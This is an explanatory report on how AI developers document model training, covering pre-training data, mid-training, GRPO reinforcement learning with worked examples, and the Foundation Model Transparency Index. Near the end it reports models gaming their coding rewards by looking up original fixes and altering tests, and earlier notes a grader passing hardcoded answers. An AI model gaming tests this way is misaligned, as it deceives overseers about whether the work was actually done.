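# What AI technical reports disclose about model training, and how outsiders assess claims they cannot verify

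## How models are trained and which documents describe it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on, and the largest models have a trillion or more. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, train such models and publish documents describing each one's size, training text and test scores. The amount of detail varies widely. Microsoft published more than a hundred pages of formulas and settings for one 2026 model, while OpenAI covered the training of another in two short paragraphs. People outside these companies can't see the training data or the computers, so for most questions about training they have little else to go on and must decide how far to trust the documents.

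### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer gathers a very large corpus, splits it into tokens, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The parameters start out random, and the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular habit of answering questions or following instructions. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) states that the model of that name was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Nvidia chips. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through 8 of the 512 blocks in each expert layer, so only about 35 billion of its trillion parameters (the active parameters) are used for any one token.

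Mid-training comes next, though the term has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) loosely defines it as any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically with more specialised data and fewer tokens than pre-training. Its purposes are clearer. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts. Microsoft AI ran two such phases, of 3.4 trillion and 150 billion tokens. It raised the share of science and mathematics from about 21 to 35 percent, and increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from 16,384 to 262,144 tokens. The result is still a base model, but one better prepared to learn reasoning later.

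The boundary between training stages is loose, so "mid-training" totals from different reports may measure different things. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, 100 billion of mid-training, and a separate long-context stage of 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size. Microsoft AI instead counts its long-context training as part of mid-training.

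Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. The developer supplies prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses, which makes it behave like an assistant. The datasets are far smaller than the pre-training corpus. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which re-ran the later training of the small open model OLMo 2, used 861,812 examples for this step. It then trained the model to favour the better response in each of 371,767 pairs.

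Another model often writes the good responses. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of the two usual ways to produce a model that reasons at length before it answers. The other is for the developer to do its own large reinforcement learning run. Distillation is faster, but it makes the developer's contribution harder to judge, because some of the new model's ability comes from the model that wrote its training data.

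Microsoft AI stresses that it used no distillation from third-party models, but it did distill from its own. It trained three specialist models by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned a single model on their recorded reasoning. When an early run collapsed, the company fine-tuned an earlier saved copy of the model on reasoning from that run and continued from there; about a million samples were enough. The same report shows that training stages can run in a different order from the textbook one. Microsoft AI went straight from mid-training to reinforcement learning and did its fine-tuning afterwards.

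### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the example answer with a score. One task Lambert uses is to write a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that call the function and compare the result with a known answer (fib(0) should give 0, fib(10) should give 55). The task, the tests and the place where the code runs together make up an environment. The model attempts the task eight times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Suppose two rollouts pass every test and earn a reward of 1, and the other six fail and earn 0.

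The update depends on how each rollout did relative to its group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method that Microsoft AI adapted, rollout $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets roughly +1.73 and each failing one roughly −0.58. The optimiser raises the probability of every token in the passing rollouts and lowers it for every token in the failing ones, with limits on how far a single update can go. This is crude, because a rollout that fails on one wrong character gets the same penalty on all its tokens, including the good ones. It still works over thousands of steps and many tasks, and Lambert points out that the gains carry over to questions outside the training set.

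If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore want tasks of medium difficulty. Microsoft AI sampled 128 rollouts per problem and kept only the problems that the model solved between 10 and 80 percent of the time. To save compute, it tried 16 rollouts first and dropped problems that already looked too easy or too hard. A group size of eight is realistic. *WildTrace* (2026) used it in a 450-step run on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

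Very little in this loop is secret. Most of the work lies in the tasks and the graders, which a sentence such as "we trained the model with RL" does not describe. A function that returns the handful of expected numbers without computing them would pass the unit tests above, so a poorly designed grader rewards cheating. Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Microsoft AI also adds a bonus for reasoning in consistent English and, for most of the run, subtracts a penalty for length. Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. To score an explanation of opportunity cost, for example, the developer needs an AI judge or a second model trained on human preferences.

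### The kinds of document

Microsoft published several documents about MAI-Thinking-1 for different readers. The technical report is for researchers and engineers who want the equations and settings. The much shorter model card, *MAI-Thinking-1*, is in Microsoft's Azure catalogue, where customers choose a model, and summarizes the training in a few sentences. Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, tells enterprise buyers that the model can take in a 600-page document and works with a widely used programming interface. The model card mentions fine-tuning "on model-generated completions" outright, while on this point the technical report's abstract says only that no third party's model was the teacher.

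OpenAI and Anthropic document their leading models mainly in system cards, which are written for people who want to know whether a model is safe to release and use, such as safety researchers, officials and cautious customers. Companies use them too. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release, Anthropic wrote that the findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards. System cards can be very long and still contain little about training. The one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and its table of contents lists "Training data and process" and the section after it on the same page. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the two models, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

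OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the two paragraphs on training mentioned at the start. They describe the data as diverse and filtered and say that RL taught the model to reason before answering, but they give no size, token count or compute figure. The card also has a change log, where one entry records that OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfigured test. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with successes such as a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark.

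Regulators also require some disclosures. OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) because of the European Union's AI Act. The document's numbered fields can be useful. OpenAI had to complete one on "model dependencies", where it wrote that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI used to publish far more about how it trained its models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports the model's 175 billion parameters, 96 layers, batch size, learning rate and 300 billion training tokens. One table lists the data sources and how many times training went through each one. Another gives the training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and shows the calculation. The researchers also disclosed a bug in the filter meant to remove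 benchmark questions from the training data, which they left uncorrected because retraining was too expensive. The disclosure was still incomplete, because the paper describes two of the datasets, Books1 and Books2, only as "internet-based books corpora", though together they hold 67 billion tokens.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer (the standard network design) trained on public and licensed data, then with RL from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the compute, the dataset construction and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the value of disclosure.

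The GPT-4 report is long and includes exam results, contamination checks, and a section on how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the plots in that section set GPT-4's compute equal to 1, so they show how performance changed with compute without giving the amount used to train GPT-4.

The change was less abrupt than these two papers make it look. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out that GPT-3.5, the generation in between, never had a flagship technical document, and that OpenAI has since spread its documentation across system cards, announcements and model pages. They find that OpenAI shares less research detail about newer models even as people use them for more purposes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on disclosure, tries to measure this kind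 of trend. Not every developer followed OpenAI. Detailed reports on Olmo 3 and MAI-Thinking-1 came out in 2025 and 2026.

### Disclosed, checkable, reproducible

Readers can easily mistake detail for evidence, so it helps to distinguish three properties of a claim. A claim is *disclosed* if the developer has published it precisely enough for it to be true or false. It is *checkable* if an outsider can obtain evidence that would show if it were false. It is *reproducible* if an outsider can repeat the training or measurement and see whether they get the same result.

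Microsoft AI's table of training data is unusually precise, but outsiders cannot confirm its figures. According to the table, MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 16.4 trillion tokens of code, drawn from 7.4 trillion unique tokens, for an average of 2.22 passes. A reader can check that division and add up the categories to reach the 30 trillion total. The figures are consistent, which rules out arithmetic errors but little else, since an invented table could also add up. Confirming the count would require the data, and *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, a news article on the release, lists the full set of datasets and data providers as undisclosed. Access to the model's parameters would not be enough either, because they contain no record of how many tokens were used in training.

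According to the same report, Microsoft AI built its pre-training system so that two runs with the same hardware, configuration and software produce bitwise identical models, and it gave up some speed to do so. This helps its engineers find faults, but outsiders cannot repeat the run because they lack the data and the in-house software.

Anyone with enough storage can check Olmo 3's token count, because the Allen Institute released the tokens used to train the base model. Repeating the training requires more than the tokens. The researchers who re-ran the later stages of OLMo 2's training needed a saved copy of the model that included the optimiser's internal state, 576 data files in the right order, and the exact version of every later dataset. They started from the end of the first and largest stage, which they did not repeat.

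Outsiders can check a benchmark score even if they don't know how the model was trained. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with public questions. Anyone with access to the model can give it the same questions and see whether it gets the same score.

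## What reports say about data, architecture and compute

Four releases from 2026 show how much developers vary in what they disclose about pre-training. Microsoft AI's technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 has 109 pages. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a 47-page technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), and made the model's parameters available for download. The model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, is much shorter and covers the architecture and test scores. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the training in less than a page. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra mentions pre-training only as one of the company's "big bets".

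| | MAI-Thinking-1 (technical report) | Kimi K3 (model card) | Claude Opus 5 (introduction to system card) | GPT-6 Astra (launch post) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 962 billion total, 34.7 billion active | 2.8 trillion total, 104 billion active | Not given | Not given |
| Tokens | 30 trillion, then 3.55 trillion in mid-training | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Data sources | Web pages, PDFs, books, journals, public code; full list withheld | Not given | Public web, public and private datasets, output of other models | Not given |
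| Data mixture | Seven categories, with shares and repeats | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Filtering | Step by step, with some thresholds | Not given | Two methods named | Not given |
| Hardware | 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips at one site | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Training time | Not given, but about three weeks by inference | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Failed experiments | Several | None, though the technical report has one | None | None |
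| Energy | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

A figure missing from one document may appear in another. OpenAI also wrote about Astra's training data in its system card and its EU summary, though the system card has no parameter or token count either.

The energy row is empty even for the longest document, Microsoft AI's, which gives no figure for the electricity used in training. Its sustainability section covers the building standard of the Phoenix data centre, the renewable diesel in the backup generators and more than $50 million for public water projects.

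### The ladder of smaller models

Beside the exact size of MAI-Thinking-1, the technical report lists the dimensions of eight models that Microsoft AI calls its scaling ladder. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. The number of layers $n$ fixes the rest of a model's shape. For example, the width, meaning how many numbers the model carries from layer to layer for each token, is

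$$D = \frac{256}{3}\,n$$

so 12 layers give a width of 1,024 and 78 layers give 6,656. MAI-Thinking-1 itself departs slightly from the pattern. A communication library needed one of the dimensions in the expert layers to be a multiple of 512, so the engineers cut it from 3,328 to 3,072.

The ladder exists because an idea that helps a small model often helps a large one less. To test a change, engineers train several sizes of model with it, keep the number of tokens per active parameter constant, and compare the results with the unchanged ladder. They first fit a curve to the unchanged models that relates the loss $\ell$ (the error in predicting text held back from training) to the training cost $C$:

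$$\ell = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

$E$ is the error that no amount of compute removes, while $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how large the rest is and how fast it shrinks. Suppose a changed model reaches loss $\ell'$ at cost $C'$. Solving the curve for cost gives what the old design would have needed to do as well, and dividing by $C'$ gives the efficiency gain:

$$EG = \frac{1}{C'}\left(\frac{A}{\ell' - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

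A gain of 1.3 means that the old design would cost 30 percent more for the same result.

Microsoft AI tested whether to put experts in every layer, as many mixture-of-experts models do, or to alternate expert layers with ordinary ones. The version with experts in every layer was slightly better when measured by arithmetic operations, with a gain of 1.03. It scored only 0.82 when measured by training time on the company's own chips, so the company kept the alternating design. In another test, results kept improving as the number of experts per layer rose from 256 to 512 and then 1,024, but the engineers stopped at 512 to keep the model efficient to train and run. Another developer could not tell from a list of the final dimensions that the first choice depended on Microsoft's hardware and software, or that the second was a compromise.

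The tests give less evidence about whether these choices were right at full size. The comparison of expert layouts used models with at most 2.6 billion active parameters, about a thirteenth of the final model's 34.7 billion. Most architecture tests used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. The final run used about 865 (30 trillion divided by 34.7 billion), because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards.

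### What the 30 trillion tokens contain

Code makes up 54.6 percent of the pre-training tokens in Microsoft AI's table. Science and engineering account for 15.8 percent, general web text for 14.9, mathematics for 5.4, PDFs for 4.7, books and journals for 3.1, and other multilingual text for 1.6. The company didn't have enough high-quality mathematics, only about 0.3 trillion tokens, so it went through them more than five times on average. It had more ordinary text than it wanted, and used about half of its web text and roughly a sixteenth of its multilingual text.

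Each dataset goes into the first row of the table that it fits, so a French science dataset counts as science. The 1.6 percent therefore understates how much of the training text is in languages other than English.

Code dominates partly because of how the company chose the mixture. It looked for the one with the lowest weighted average error on nearly 40 test sets, with weights that reflected what it wanted the model to be good at: 50 percent for coding, 17.5 percent each for science and mathematics, 10 percent for general knowledge and 5 percent for multilingual text. Engineers trained several thousand small models on different mixtures to see how each kind of data affected test results. They chose the final mixture by alternately adjusting the shares within and between categories, with a limit of eight passes through any dataset. Outsiders cannot rerun the search, because many of the tests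 use private material such as Microsoft's own code and worked solutions commissioned from vendors.

The filtering pipeline is easier to copy. Web pages come from Microsoft's own crawler and from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Software extracts the text, applies legal and adult-content filters, and deletes exact copies, then near copies at a similarity threshold of 0.8. A small outside model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, finds documents with much the same meaning, such as independent solutions to one programming exercise, and the engineers keep only a few from each cluster. Language models help select useful passages from some sites, but they can only keep or delete text. To keep benchmark questions out of the training data, Microsoft drops everything from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, and searches all its sources for close matches to test items. It concedes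 that these methods are imperfect and miss some leaked questions.

The report is much less clear about where the text came from. Microsoft AI withholds the list of datasets, and it sorts text by subject and format, so no category separates licensed text from crawled text. Publishers cannot tell from the report whether Microsoft trained on their books, or how much of the corpus the company paid for.

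### Failed experiments and the final run

One of the report's most useful passages for other developers may be its account of small tests that gave a misleading result. While working on an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI compared two data mixtures, one about half code and the other with much more science. In small tests, the science-heavy mixture led to better predictions of science text, as expected. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, keeping everything else the same. The science-heavy model was better at predicting science text at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through training and finished ahead.

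Engineers noticed two sources with good science content but many near-duplicates and little variety. These made up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the other. The engineers hypothesize that such text helps a small model a great deal, but that a large model soon has little left to learn from it. The result comes from a single pair of runs, so it is weak evidence for that explanation. It is still enough to contradict the common assumption, on which small-scale tests depend, that the better of two mixtures for a small model is also better for a large one. Microsoft AI afterwards paid more attention to how each mixture performed as models grew, and it reports that the best candidate no longer changed with scale in the search for MAI-Thinking-1's mixture.

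Microsoft also prints the loss curve of the final run without smoothing. The curve has several spikes early in training, mostly on coding data, when too many tokens went to a few experts. Moonshot had reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its model, the predecessor of Kimi K3, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no spikes. Outsiders can't check either claim, though Microsoft had little reason to invent spikes.

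The Kimi K3 report describes a design that Moonshot rejected, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis. Developers often use an existing image model, such as SigLIP, as the starting point for the part of a model that processes images. When Moonshot tried this, training was less stable throughout. An image component trained from scratch did as well on vision tests, so Moonshot used that instead. The notes sensibly caution that this result may not hold for much smaller models.

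Microsoft AI does not state how long its final pre-training run took, but the length can be estimated from two other figures. The run's "goodput", the ideal training time divided by the actual time, was 90.0 percent, and 51 hours were lost. If 51 hours is a tenth of the total, the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. The company says the 6.5 hours it spent redoing work after failures made up 15 percent of the lost time, but the correct share is 13 percent.

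The three-week figure also doesn't reliably show how much computing went into the model. The company had already trained the two 23-billion-parameter models on 20 trillion tokens each, another model of that size on 30 trillion, and the thousands of small ones. The chips did useful arithmetic at about 20 percent of their rated speed in the final run, partly because the company uses settings that make its runs repeatable.

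### One paragraph on data

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, and its introduction has one paragraph on training data. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". It lists deduplication and classification as cleaning methods but gives no thresholds or quantities. More than half of the paragraph is about ClaudeBot, the company's web crawler, which follows site owners' instructions for crawlers and does not access pages behind a password, sign-in or CAPTCHA.

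The lack of detail matters most for synthetic data. Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in pre-training and tried to filter such text out of its sources. Anthropic used some, but it does not specify how much, which models wrote it or which stage of training included it. Its wording would fit a share of 1 percent or 40 percent, so readers cannot tell how much Opus 5 learned from other AI systems.

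The statements about the crawler are the easiest to check, because website owners keep logs of visits and can see whether ClaudeBot requested pages they had told it to avoid. The logs would not show a crawler operating under another name, or a copy of the same page that Anthropic obtained in a dataset.

Anthropic gives a single knowledge cutoff for Opus 5, May 2026, while Microsoft AI gives four for MAI-Thinking-1, ranging from June 2025 for code to March 2026 for books and journals. MAI-Thinking-1's training data may therefore include a book from early 2026 but not a software library released in autumn 2025.

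OpenAI's launch post for Astra lists about 40 test results, with footnotes on how the company ran the tests. One footnote quotes an instruction that OpenAI added for a single coding benchmark. The post also gives prices, such as $10 per million input tokens, but no information about the model's size, its training text or the machines that trained it.

### Open weights and open data

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters (also called weights). It has open data if the developer also publishes the text it trained on, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Journalists often call both kinds "open", but outsiders can check different things about each.

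Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 but not its training data. Anyone with enough storage can download the weights and confirm much of the architecture listed in the model card, including 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and 896 experts, of which 16 are used for each token. Diogenes / Oratis also count six repositories of engineering code that Moonshot released under permissive licences, including the code for the model's attention mechanism and the library that spreads its experts across many chips. Moonshot described how it collected the training data, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that nobody can repeat the training from scratch without the datasets.

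NVIDIA (2026) offers Kimi K3 through its own service and wrote a separate model card for it. NVIDIA entered "Undisclosed" in the card's fields for the size of the training data and for how the developer collected and labelled it. Such second-hand cards can also introduce errors. NVIDIA lists a modified MIT licence, but Moonshot AI released the weights under its own Kimi K3 License, which Diogenes / Oratis describe as more restrictive than the licences on the code.

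The lack of information about training data also makes Moonshot's main technical claim hard to interpret. In the model card, Moonshot AI credits the new architecture with improving "scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over Kimi K2. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) repeats this as 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute and also credits the architecture. But the abstract of *Kimi K3* attributes the same gain to the architecture together with "refined training and data recipes". Outsiders can study the architecture in the released files, but they can't tell how much of the gain came from better data, which other developers would not get by copying the design.

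Open weights allow some measurements that most closed models rule out. Microsoft AI tested how well several base models predict private text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The test needs the probability that a model assigns to each piece of text, which most paid interfaces do not provide, so all the outside models in the comparison had open weights. One was DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. It beat Microsoft's model on all four tests, including code, where it scored 0.2401 against 0.2441. Microsoft AI had tuned its data mixture on tests of this kind, which should have favoured its own model, so DeepSeek's lead is fairly convincing. However, DeepSeek's model is larger, and the test cannot separate the effect of size from that of better training data.

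### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project of university researchers, tracks whether companies in general are disclosing more or less, which a few documents cannot show. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. Twenty of the indicators concern training data. To satisfy these, a company must, for instance, name the five main sources for each way it acquired data. Nine concern compute, including hardware, energy use and environmental impact. Others cover the model's risks, its release and its effects on society.

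The researchers asked each of the 13 companies for a report on its own practices, and seven prepared one. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected public information with help from AI agents and checked by hand what the agents found. They then scored the companies and discussed the results with them.

The 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored an average of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and what effects that use has. None of the 13 adequately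 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

The scores also suggest that Kimi K3's combination of open weights and undisclosed data is common. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones, but the open-weight developers fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies.

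An indicator records whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. A company that published an invented token count could score a point higher than one that openly refused to give the number. The index covers 13 developers and leaves out some of those with the most detailed documents, including Microsoft and Moonshot.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues revised the indicators for 2025 and changed the set of companies, adding Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Scores also depend on whether companies participate. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 largely because the researchers began asking companies for reports, in which companies disclosed information they had not published before. Mistral lost 37 points in 2025, more than any other company, and was one of the six without a report of its own that year.

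Rankings are less sensitive than averages to a change of indicators, and they moved a great deal. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed, even though the compute indicators stayed largely the same between editions. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and its energy use as 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. It gave neither figure in 2025 and was still among the three highest scorers.

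## What reports say about reinforcement learning

Developers disclose some parts of a reinforcement learning (RL) run much more readily than others. The RL chapter in Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1, one of the fullest accounts of such a run, gives nearly all the formulas and settings but only outlines the tasks and graders.

| Part of the run | What the chapter gives | What it leaves out |
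|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A mid-trained model with no earlier exposure to recorded reasoning | Little |
| Task set | Sizes, subjects, methods of building and filtering | The tasks and a full list of sources |
| Environments | Numbers left after most stages of filtering | The environments and the final number used |
| Graders | The types of grader and what each one scores | The AI judges' prompts |
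| Reward formula | The formula, with weights for language and length | Weights for combining graders in the helpfulness run |
| Update algorithm | The formula and its settings | Source code |
| Rollout settings | Group size, length limits, sampling method, maximum age of a rollout | Little |
| Length of the run | "Thousands of steps", with charts of progress | Duration in days |
| Compute | Number of chips in the largest job | Total chip-hours or FLOP |
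| Merging of specialists | Each specialist's share of the data, learning rate, number of passes | The data |

### The update rule

Microsoft AI started from GRPO, the published method that compares each rollout with others on the same task. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

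$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid q,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid q,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $q$ for a prompt and $G$ for the number of rollouts in its group. The $i$-th rollout is $y_i$, its length in tokens is $|y_i|$, its $t$-th token is $y_{i,t}$, and the tokens before that one are $y_{i,<t}$. The current model gives the token probability $\pi_\theta$, and the slightly older copy that generated the rollout gives it probability $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The rollout's advantage is $A_i$, $\epsilon$ sets how far one update can go, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and their groups.

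If the old copy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the current model gives it 0.15, the ratio $r$ is 1.5. In a rollout with a positive advantage, the objective grows with $r$, so the optimiser makes the token more likely. Once $r$ passes $1+\epsilon$, the clipped term is the smaller of the two and stays constant, so raising the probability further does not increase the objective. In a rollout with a negative advantage, the optimiser lowers the token's probability until $r$ reaches $1-\epsilon$. Dividing by the total number of tokens gives each token equal weight, so a long rollout counts for more than a short one.

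The advantage depends on the reward, and Microsoft AI prints its reward formula with the weights:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{task}} + 0.5\,R_{\mathrm{lang}} - 0.25\,R_{\mathrm{len}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the grader's score. $R_{\mathrm{lang}}$ starts at 1 and drops by 0.005 for every non-English word in the model's reasoning, to a minimum of 0. $R_{\mathrm{len}}$ is the share of the length limit the rollout used, multiplied by the share of rollouts that solved the problem.

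Take the eight attempts at the Fibonacci function again, of which two passed. Suppose that all eight are equally long and that one of the passing attempts contains 100 non-English words. The length penalty is then the same for all eight and cancels out when the mean is subtracted, so it can be ignored. The passing attempt in clean English earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the mixed-language one earns 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and each failing attempt earns 0.5. The mean is 0.719 and the standard deviation 0.384, which gives

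$$A=\frac{1.5-0.719}{0.384}\approx+2.03,\qquad \frac{1.25-0.719}{0.384}\approx+1.38,\qquad \frac{0.5-0.719}{0.384}\approx-0.57$$

When the only reward was pass or fail, both passing attempts had an advantage of +1.73. With the language bonus, the model learns more from the one in clean English. Microsoft AI added the bonus because mixed-language reasoning tended to appear shortly before a run became unstable.

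The length penalty is smaller on hard problems, so the model can reason for longer where it needs to. A rollout that uses its whole allowance loses about 0.06 if a quarter of the attempts at the problem succeed, and about 0.19 if three quarters do.

Microsoft AI also changed the clipping. The lower limit is 0.4, and the upper limit moves between 2.5 and 5 depending on the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. While entropy is below a target of 0.3, the software raises the upper limit by 0.25 at each step, so that unlikely tokens in good rollouts can gain probability faster. A model that becomes too certain writes almost the same answer every time, which leaves GRPO with almost no differences to compare.

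The other change caps $r$ at 50. In the original formula, when a token in a failing rollout has become much more likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, which has no bound. With $r$ at 200 and an advantage of −0.57, a single token contributes −114 to the sum. Microsoft AI added the cap after finding that such cases sometimes caused huge, destabilising updates. Above the cap, the term no longer changes with the parameters, so the token does not affect the update.

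The runs were still unstable with the corrected formula because one program generated the rollouts and another computed the updates. Even with identical parameters, the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities, so $r$ differs from 1 before the model has learned anything. These differences built up over long rollouts, and several early runs collapsed. Restarting from a copy saved shortly before the collapse often failed because the damage had begun many steps earlier. The engineers reduced the mismatch by using the same 16-bit number format in both programs and making the update program reuse the choice of experts from the rollout. A developer who had only the GRPO formula would have to discover these problems independently.

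Microsoft AI describes its settings in enough detail to reveal an inconsistency. One passage gives a total of 128 rollouts per problem, including 16 trial rollouts. The description of the software gives 16 trial rollouts followed by "an additional 128", for a total of 144. The difference probably matters little for the result, but someone repeating the run would have to guess which total was used.

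### Microsoft's three specialist runs

The specialist run for science, mathematics and contest programming was the longest of the three. Microsoft AI collected more than five million questions with known answers from textbooks, academic PDFs, forums, competition archives and vendors. Mathematics makes up 58.5 percent of the questions, physics 13.2 percent and chemistry 10.9 percent. A program or an AI judge compares the model's final answer with the known one. The grader runs the model's code against tests for the 160,000 programming problems.

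A third of the questions were originally proofs and about a tenth were multiple choice. Microsoft AI rewrote most of them as questions with a single checkable answer, because proofs are hard to grade and a model can guess the right option in multiple choice. It then had four models of different strength attempt each question several times. If the strongest model rarely reached the listed answer, a judge compared that answer with the model's most common answer, with neither labeled. When the judge preferred the model's answer, the company treated the listed answer as probably wrong and discarded the question. This is a sensible way to remove errors, but it also removes good questions on which the judge makes the same mistake as the model. Microsoft AI gives no error rate for the judge, so readers can't tell how often that happened.

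The second run taught the model to act as an agent, which uses tools in a series of steps and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Most of the coding tasks came from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Microsoft AI began with 102 million and kept 4.87 million that had been accepted, included tests, and were linked to a description of a problem. An AI agent built a working copy of the project for 2.08 million of these. In 745,452 cases, at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it, which gives the grader something to check. The engineers then kept only the tasks for which an empty answer failed and the human fix passed in repeated trials. This left 265,617 tasks from 94,044 projects, about one in eighteen of the 4.87 million.

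That number is not the size of the training set, though readers would often take it for that. After these checks, an agent rewrote task descriptions that were too vague, and the company generated new problems from some of the rejected environments. It also added more than 150 simulated services, such as travel booking, with about 130,000 tasks, and mixed in questions from the science run. The chapter omits the total number of coding tasks after these steps and the proportions of the mixture. The proportions would be useful to another developer because Microsoft AI found that science questions improved coding and tool use, while agent tasks did not affect performance on science.

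Models also found ways to earn the reward without doing the work. Some searched the web for the original fix, some found it in the project's stored history, and others altered the tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted all later history and restored the test files before grading, but it concedes that subtler tampering is not easy to prevent. These details matter as much as the update rule, because a developer who used the same algorithm and projects but left the later history in place would be training the model to look up answers.

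The third run, for helpfulness and safety, used the most complicated graders. A reward model, trained on human ratings, takes several responses together and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each. Its first score is the most reliable, so the software reruns it with a different response first each time. The reward is the predicted probability of a score of 5. AI judges then check safety, style and other qualities, and simple programs check instructions such as a word limit.

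Microsoft AI gives any response that breaks its safety policy the minimum reward, whatever its other scores, because averaging the scores could let good writing make up for a dangerous answer. In an audit, the reward model still gave a 3 or higher to 87.8 percent of the responses that broke the policy. For some other prompts, a less important grader counts only when all the rollouts in the group tie on the more important one.

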